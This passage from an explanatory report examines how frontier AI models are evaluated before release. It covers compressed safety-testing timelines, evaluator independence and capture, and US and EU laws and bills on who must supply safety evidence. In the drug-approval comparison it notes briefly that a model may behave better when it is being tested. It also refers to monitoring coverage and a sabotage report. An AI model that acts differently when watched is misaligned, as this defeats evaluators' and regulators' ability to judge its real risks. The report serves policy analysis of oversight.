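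Vaughan found that the managers who approved the Challenger launch had mostly followed NASA's rules. She rejects the popular explanation that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. If she is right, an auditor who checked only whether NASA followed its procedures would probably have passed it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated many of its checks on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. It had long let Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on its behalf, and in a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the employees who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

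Late in development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not know. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots would need. A jury later acquitted one of the two.

Delegation has a reasonable defence, since the FAA could never have employed enough engineers to check everything itself, and flying became far safer during decades when it delegated much of the work. But a regulator that relies on a company's account needs some way to discover what the company has left out. The FAA also had the legal power to refuse approval, which an AI evaluator who reviews a company by invitation lacks.

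### Less time to test

AI developers usually decide how long testers get. In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o. According to the Washington Post, the company compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week, and one person familiar with the events said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

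An OpenAI representative told the newspaper that the timing had been "squeezed" but that a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed them and agreed with executives that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version that had already been tested. This was sensible because it let the company act on a bad result without cancelling the launch. The representative still said they would not want to do it that way again.

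A year later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing again. The story, summarised in Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), cited eight people and said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to assess models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that OpenAI said automated tests had made the process faster and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

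Automation saves time on tests that already exist but helps less with dangers nobody has thought of. In 2022, testers were still working out what to test for. According to Windows Central, one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities became apparent only two months into testing.

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collects the access times that companies and testers have disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 compiled the list and miclchen spot-checked it. The table shows some of the entries.

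| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most such tests, and every period in the table is shorter. The periods don't show a steady decline. Many companies disclose nothing, so the list may not be typical. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) states that outside evaluators also often get limited access to the model and limited information about it.

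A short test can find real problems, but finding none is weaker evidence of safety than it would be after a longer test. Apollo Research applied this reasoning when it tested Claude Opus 4.6. It gave no formal assessment because it decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop. Anthropic disclosed this and released the model anyway.

### What staff may say

Employees often know about a problem long before outsiders could find it, but they may have signed away the right to discuss it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the terms. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had banned criticism of the company, and said it would not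 enforce the ban against people who raised safety concerns.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn regulators and the public about risks. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

Companies have legitimate secrets, including details of their safeguards that would help attackers. A ban on criticism is harder to justify, because it also covers opinions that reveal nothing confidential. Under such a ban, if no former employee says that a company rushed its tests, outsiders can't tell whether the tests were careful or the employees were afraid to speak.

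### Commitments under competition

A reviewer can check whether a company kept a promise only if the promise is still in force when it becomes difficult to keep. From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world might become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. OpenAI had allowed for a similar decision in April 2025, when it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

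The argument is serious, because a pause by one company would not stop the others. But every company can make it, and if they all do, none has a limit it will keep under pressure. The case somewhat resembles NASA's treatment of the damaged rings, because the standard changed instead of the conduct. An important difference is that Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, so outsiders could object. The new policy also committed the company to publishing regular risk reports.

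In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic by giving embedded evaluators the same access as employees, but the company has so far only partly kept that pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the four groups that OpenAI signed up in November for a first phase, but writes that the agreements fall short of what Altman pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

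### Depending on the company for access

An evaluator who takes no money from a company may still need its permission to access the model, and often to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes contracts that require assessors to submit their publications for written approval and that treat assessors' results as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It also offers to pay every assessor, in money or free use of its models, and does not make payment depend on the results.

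In its June review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. Both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR changed no conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned that the public should not treat the review as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

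The companies in METR's earlier four-company pilot had no right to approve the final report. METR called this a meaningful improvement, but in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* it also explained how its need for good relations with companies had influenced the work:

- Any company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact such information, and METR noted this only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
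- METR objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason.
- METR left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.
- METR tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies.

The right to leave silently matters most for readers who want to know about the whole industry. If a fifth company had joined, seen worrying results and left, the report might have looked the same. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers would have no way to find out.

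METR lists the fourth item as an effect of its relationships with the companies. It may be harmless, since omitting a weak and irrelevant claim is ordinary editing. But a reviewer who demands stronger evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones will produce a report that is too favourable, even if every sentence in it is true. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for the disclosure, since few auditors in any industry publish how a client relationship affected their work.

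The companies also have a reasonable case, since they gave METR unreleased models and internal records when no law required it, and some might have refused to take part under stricter terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that when information is too sensitive to publish, the practical choice is to show it to an outsider who can publish reasoned conclusions.

### Ties between evaluators and companies

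Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR meets the usual version of this test because it takes no funding from the leading AI companies. Anthropic's evaluators also include the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. Financial auditors face strict limits on selling other services to the companies they audit, and Brundage and colleagues want the same separation for AI. They also want auditors to avoid earning much of their revenue from one client. Other industries often cap that share at 10% or 15%, which would be hard to meet with so few leading AI companies to audit.

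Staff moves and personal ties also connect evaluators to the companies they assess. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined the board after the investigation ended. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from the audit.

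None of this shows that anyone softened a finding. METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey and listed objections to the 2025 sabotage report, which is evidence that it can be blunt with a company it knows well. But independence rules exist because outsiders usually can't tell whether a relationship has affected a judgement, so they still have good reason to want those rules.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation and research organisations, has written such rules in a standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) lists gaps in it. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman also doubts that the standard can stop a company from using future access as leverage over evaluators, who may still worry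 about being invited back even after disclosing every financial tie.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, also objects that many of the forum's members grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has paid for much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. Some of the movement's donors have invested in AI companies, which could make evaluators too gentle. Jaan Tallinn, for example, led Anthropic's first large funding round and also gives heavily to AI safety groups.

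Evaluators who share the movement's priorities may also look hardest for catastrophic risks and overlook more ordinary harms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would address the investments but not which risks evaluators study. To change that, governments or other funders would need to pay evaluators with different priorities.

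### Evaluators who share an office

Embedded evaluators see far more than visitors do, but they may come to think like the staff. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, join the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

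Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that visiting evaluators usually test a finished model shortly before release, which is too late to catch failures like the attack on Hugging Face. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo is one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, so it has an interest in promoting this approach, but its point about timing is correct. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo concedes that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

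Chiodo objects to auditors becoming part of the company, but not to their having contact with staff. He says they need access to people more than to documents, because someone who receives a million documents can get no more done than someone who receives none.

The United States has long placed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and it protects their independence in two ways. The government employs the inspectors, so the plant can't dismiss them, and it moves them to another site after at most seven years. AI evaluators could be rotated in the same way fairly easily if there were enough of them. Protecting them from dismissal would be harder, because an AI company can usually end its arrangement with an evaluator.

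There are not enough evaluators. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, or nobody can audit that role. Many of these experts work for AI companies or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, but accept that long ones could leave too few qualified people. As a compromise, they suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no direct stake in the company. This seems reasonable if the lead auditor understands the work well enough to notice a biased answer.

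### Which remedies fit

Each remedy deals with only some of these weaknesses, and few AI companies have tried the stronger ones.

| Remedy | Weakness it addresses | Use with AI developers by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication rights | Companies can block or soften findings | Tried in part |
| Money from outside the company | Auditors please whoever pays them | Tried, by METR and government institutes |
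| A central fund that pays for audits | Auditors please whoever pays them | Only proposed |
| Auditors whom an outside body assigns | Companies choose lenient auditors and drop strict ones | Only proposed |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff are afraid to speak | Tried in part, through company policies and some laws |
| Internal audit that reports to the board | Managers control the people who check them | Proposed, with little sign of use |

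Publication rights have already allowed METR to report that Anthropic's private estimate of its research speed-up was higher than its public wording suggested. According to Krywko, Anthropic has also said it can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Edwards still expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. A neutral referee for disputed redactions would help, since readers often have to trust either the developer or the reviewer.

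Pooled funding on its own would probably change less than the Gujarat result suggests. METR takes no money from the companies and still felt pressure to maintain its relationships with them. In Gujarat, a plant could influence its auditor by threatening to hire someone else. An AI company can influence even an unpaid evaluator by withholding its next model. To remove that power, someone other than the company would have to choose the evaluator and guarantee access.

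Random assignment is also harder with so few evaluators. In its first year, the Gujarat experiment could draw on dozens of audit firms, any of which could measure the same pollutants. If only two or three groups can test a model for deception, a company will soon know them all. Back-checks might be easier to introduce. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests on the same version of the model, without either evaluator knowing in advance which tests would be repeated. This would catch careless or biased work, but not a danger that neither evaluator had thought to test for.

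Evidence from other industries supports protecting whistleblowers. In 2010 Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees had exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the financial regulator 7%. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%. The sample leaves out frauds that nobody discovered, but the higher share in health care suggests that rewards matter as well as protection. Brundage and colleagues mention such rewards as a way to detect whether an AI company has withheld evidence from its auditors.

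Internal audit is standard at listed companies and banks. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe a team with broad access to company records that reports directly to the board. It could check the model's tests, the systems around the model, and how the company makes decisions. Checks on the model go out of date fastest and need the scarcest experts, while checks on decision-making last longer and cost less. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies had independent checks on governance or on whether they followed their own safety policies.

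Such a team could have helped at OpenAI in 2024 by telling the board that a launch date had reduced the time for safety tests. Who the team reported to would matter a great deal. The official inquiry into the Challenger accident found that some of NASA's safety staff worked under the managers whose work they were supposed to check. Reporting to the board would avoid that problem, but directors may want a launch as much as the managers do, and they can keep the team's findings secret. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough on its own to give outsiders credible assurance.

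## Laws, pledges and proposals on who must supply the evidence

A company that can choose or dismiss its evaluator will usually keep that power unless a government takes it away. Rules on AI evidence are easiest to compare by asking who must show what, to whom, and what happens if the evidence is missing.

### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate models that pose "systemic risk", including by adversarial testing. By default, the requirement covers any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Companies may refuse to sign it, as Meta did, but must then show compliance another way. Signatories report each model's risks and safeguards to the EU's AI Office but don't need its approval before release.

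Signatories also agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, whom they choose themselves. A company can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. It can also skip it if it searched early and found nobody suitable, provided it accounts for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators there are, but it lets a company release a model without outside evidence.

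A model stays on sale unless the European Commission orders the company to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can also test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In the United States, the binding rules on frontier models come from the states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report, compares laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also say how far outside evaluators took part, so a company that used none can comply by saying so. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million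 per violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but can't use the law to block a model.

Late amendments made New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similar to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law requires an outside evaluator or lets the state veto a release.

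A duty to supply evidence is weak if the company decides whether the duty applies. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found published audits from only 18. The law exempted tools that did not weigh heavily in a decision, and employers judged for themselves whether their tools did, so outsiders could not tell which of the other 373 were breaking the law.

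### The White House's reviews and accord

The federal government began with voluntary arrangements, which have become harder to refuse. In June, an executive order set up voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). By late July, the White House was close to finishing a framework for reviewing models before release, according to Hess (2026) in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, who also reported doubts about whether it was voluntary.

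The framework was still unpublished in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*, asks which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters for verification because the UK AI Security Institute depends on such sharing. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the think tank Third Way, describes the result as ad hoc governance, in which the White House decides on releases through executive orders and export controls. The government can therefore block a model in practice, but outsiders don't know what evidence would persuade it to do so.

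Companies pledged in a voluntary 2026 White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Because the companies do the hiring, they can choose their own auditors.

A voluntary pledge can have legal consequences. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that misdescribes its safety work may face a lawsuit for deception even if no law required the work. But this risk gives companies a reason to promise less, and it doesn't affect those that promise nothing. For that reason, Senator Schiff argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving,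 Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that a law should require independent monitors at every company.

### The bills in Congress

Three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

The FRONTIER Act makes developers pay for evidence but makes the government prove danger. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party for the version introduced in July. Its terms appear in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

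- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether it complies.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending must also retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO), which judges whether the framework and safeguards are adequate.
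- An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes this flexibility because Congress would not have to write technical standards into law. Separating the two checks is also sensible, because a company can comply fully with a weak framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* argues that outside reviews can make companies follow their frameworks more closely, though the reviews cost money and pose some risk to information security.

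The standard for "adequate" is harder to defend. Safeguards count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an IVO would also have to estimate the benefits, and a very useful model could pass despite posing a larger risk.

A developer that failed to retain an IVO would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A year of maximum fines for one violation would total $365 million, about 7% of revenue for a company at the $5 billion threshold but less than 1% for one with $50 billion. The model could stay in use meanwhile. To order a halt, the Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk and justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The July bill also made such orders the only way for federal officials to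 restrict a model on these grounds, which would have reduced the White House's informal power.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, is not a formal sponsor of the new version. Like the other two bills, it leaves stronger state laws in place. In September, by contrast, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

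Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. A model without the required evidence would stay off the market. IVOs would do the testing, as under FRONTIER. Hashim and colleagues don't say who would choose the IVOs, although who chose the auditors made a great difference to pollution audits in Gujarat.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would require developers to accept government evaluators inside their companies. The evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which matters because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Celeste Maloy, the draft's Republican sponsor, said in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs'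 *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide use.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. Eighteen months before the draft appeared, Anthropic's most capable model was Claude Opus 4, which the company considered unreliable on complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes. Standards written for the models of December 2026 could likewise be out of date by the time they took effect.

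### What the companies propose

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He bases his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American stockbrokers fund and the government's securities regulator oversees.

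A single body would stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator. But to keep a model off the market, it would need legal backing similar to FINRA's. FINRA can expel a broker, which is a serious penalty because the law requires most brokers to belong. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that nobody has settled who would pay for the AI body or whether companies would have to give it access. If companies could refuse, the body would depend on their cooperation, much as METR does now.

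Anthropic's position has shifted. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a stronger plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The value of the outside testing would depend on who chose the testers, and Anthropic currently chooses its own.

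| Rule or proposal | Does the developer choose the evaluator? | Can a government block a model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, though the Commission can also appoint experts | Yes, after finding a problem |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Yes, if it uses one at all | No |
| White House accord | Yes | Not under the accord, but in practice through other federal powers |
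| FRONTIER Act | Yes, from a licensed list (July version) | Yes, by emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | Not settled in published summaries | Yes, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | No, the government evaluates | Yes |
| Industry standards body | No, the body would test | Only if a law provided for it |
| Amodei's November proposals | Not settled in the outline | Yes, including during training |

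### Drug approval and financial audit

Third Way argues that the United States should vet AI before it reaches the public, as it says the country already does with cars, medicines and nuclear technology. This is wrong about cars, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly tests them after they go on sale. Medicines are vetted before sale, and their history shows how much it matters whether a company can sell a product when the regulator has not made a decision. Under a 1938 law, a company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but could generally start selling it after 60 days if the agency raised no objection. Since 1962 the company has had to wait for approval and show that the drug works.

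Drug companies run and pay for their own trials. This works without independent testers because the FDA can see the detailed data, inspect the trial sites and refuse approval. AI developers could supply evidence on the same terms, but it would be harder to interpret. Unlike a drug, which is a fixed substance with a stated use, a general-purpose model has many uses and may behave better when it is being tested. People also actively try to defeat its safeguards, and its developer may change those safeguards a month after approval. Approval before sale would also come too late to prevent harm that a model does inside the company, a risk that a drug in storage doesn't pose.

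Financial audit is closer to FRONTIER. Listed companies choose and pay a private auditor, and a public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors. Congress created the board in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose audited accounts had hidden its debts. An article in Fortune (August 2026) argues that independent verification of AI could develop in the same way and give insurers a basis for pricing the risks.

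Oversight hasn't made auditors reliable. The board's staff estimated that in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors often pick difficult ones, but these failures occurred at experienced firms applying detailed standards. AI verifiers have no equivalent of accounting rules to define a correct answer, and no equivalent of invoices and bank records for tracing a model's intentions. Some of the harms people fear from AI also can't be undone, whereas investors can recover some of their money after a bad audit.

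### Who should have to prove what?

Some critics think evaluation has put the burden of proof in the wrong place. The company carries on unless evaluators find something alarming, so in effect the public has to prove that the model is dangerous. These critics argue that when experts disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, the company should have to prove that it won't.

Defenders of evaluation answer that nobody can yet supply such proof. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's proposal for federal rules because its evaluations and audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also warns that it is very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to. Defenders add that the FDA gained its powers in stages, and that lawmakers will find it easier to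 require tests that already exist. That is plausible, but Congress passed the 1938 and 1962 laws only after medicines had killed or injured many people.

The two sides disagree less about what evidence to require than about what to do when it is inconclusive. The FDA does not require proof that a drug is safe in every circumstance, and MONITOR and SAFE would not require it of a model. A developer can supply evidence for a limited claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator will accept a 1 in 5,000 chance of catastrophe, and that the best evidence puts the chance somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 500. The model would be held back if the developer had to show that the risk is acceptable, but it would go on sale if the government had to show that the risk is unacceptable.

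There is a good case for making the developer wait when the potential harms are severe and irreversible, since the developer has most of the evidence and can gather more. The case is weaker for ordinary harms that a company can repair or pay for, where delay also deprives people of something useful.

Others object that strict rules would protect the largest companies, which can best afford to comply. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". FRONTIER's spending thresholds partly address this objection by sparing start-ups from hiring an IVO, but a smaller company could then build an equally dangerous model and face lighter checks. The July version would let the regulator raise the thresholds, which would exempt more companies. The shortage of evaluators is a harder problem, because a large developer could occupy most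 of them while a newcomer waited for approval.

A government that demands evidence also needs staff who can judge it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, wants government examiners to test each major developer's models and inspect its practices, with private verifiers only as a supplement. In September, ARI, FAR.AI and other groups asked Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits and government-set safety standards. But Third Way puts the budget of CAISI, the American government's testing centre, at $15 million. A developer that barely met FRONTIER's top spending threshold would spend an average of more than 200 times that much on AI each year.
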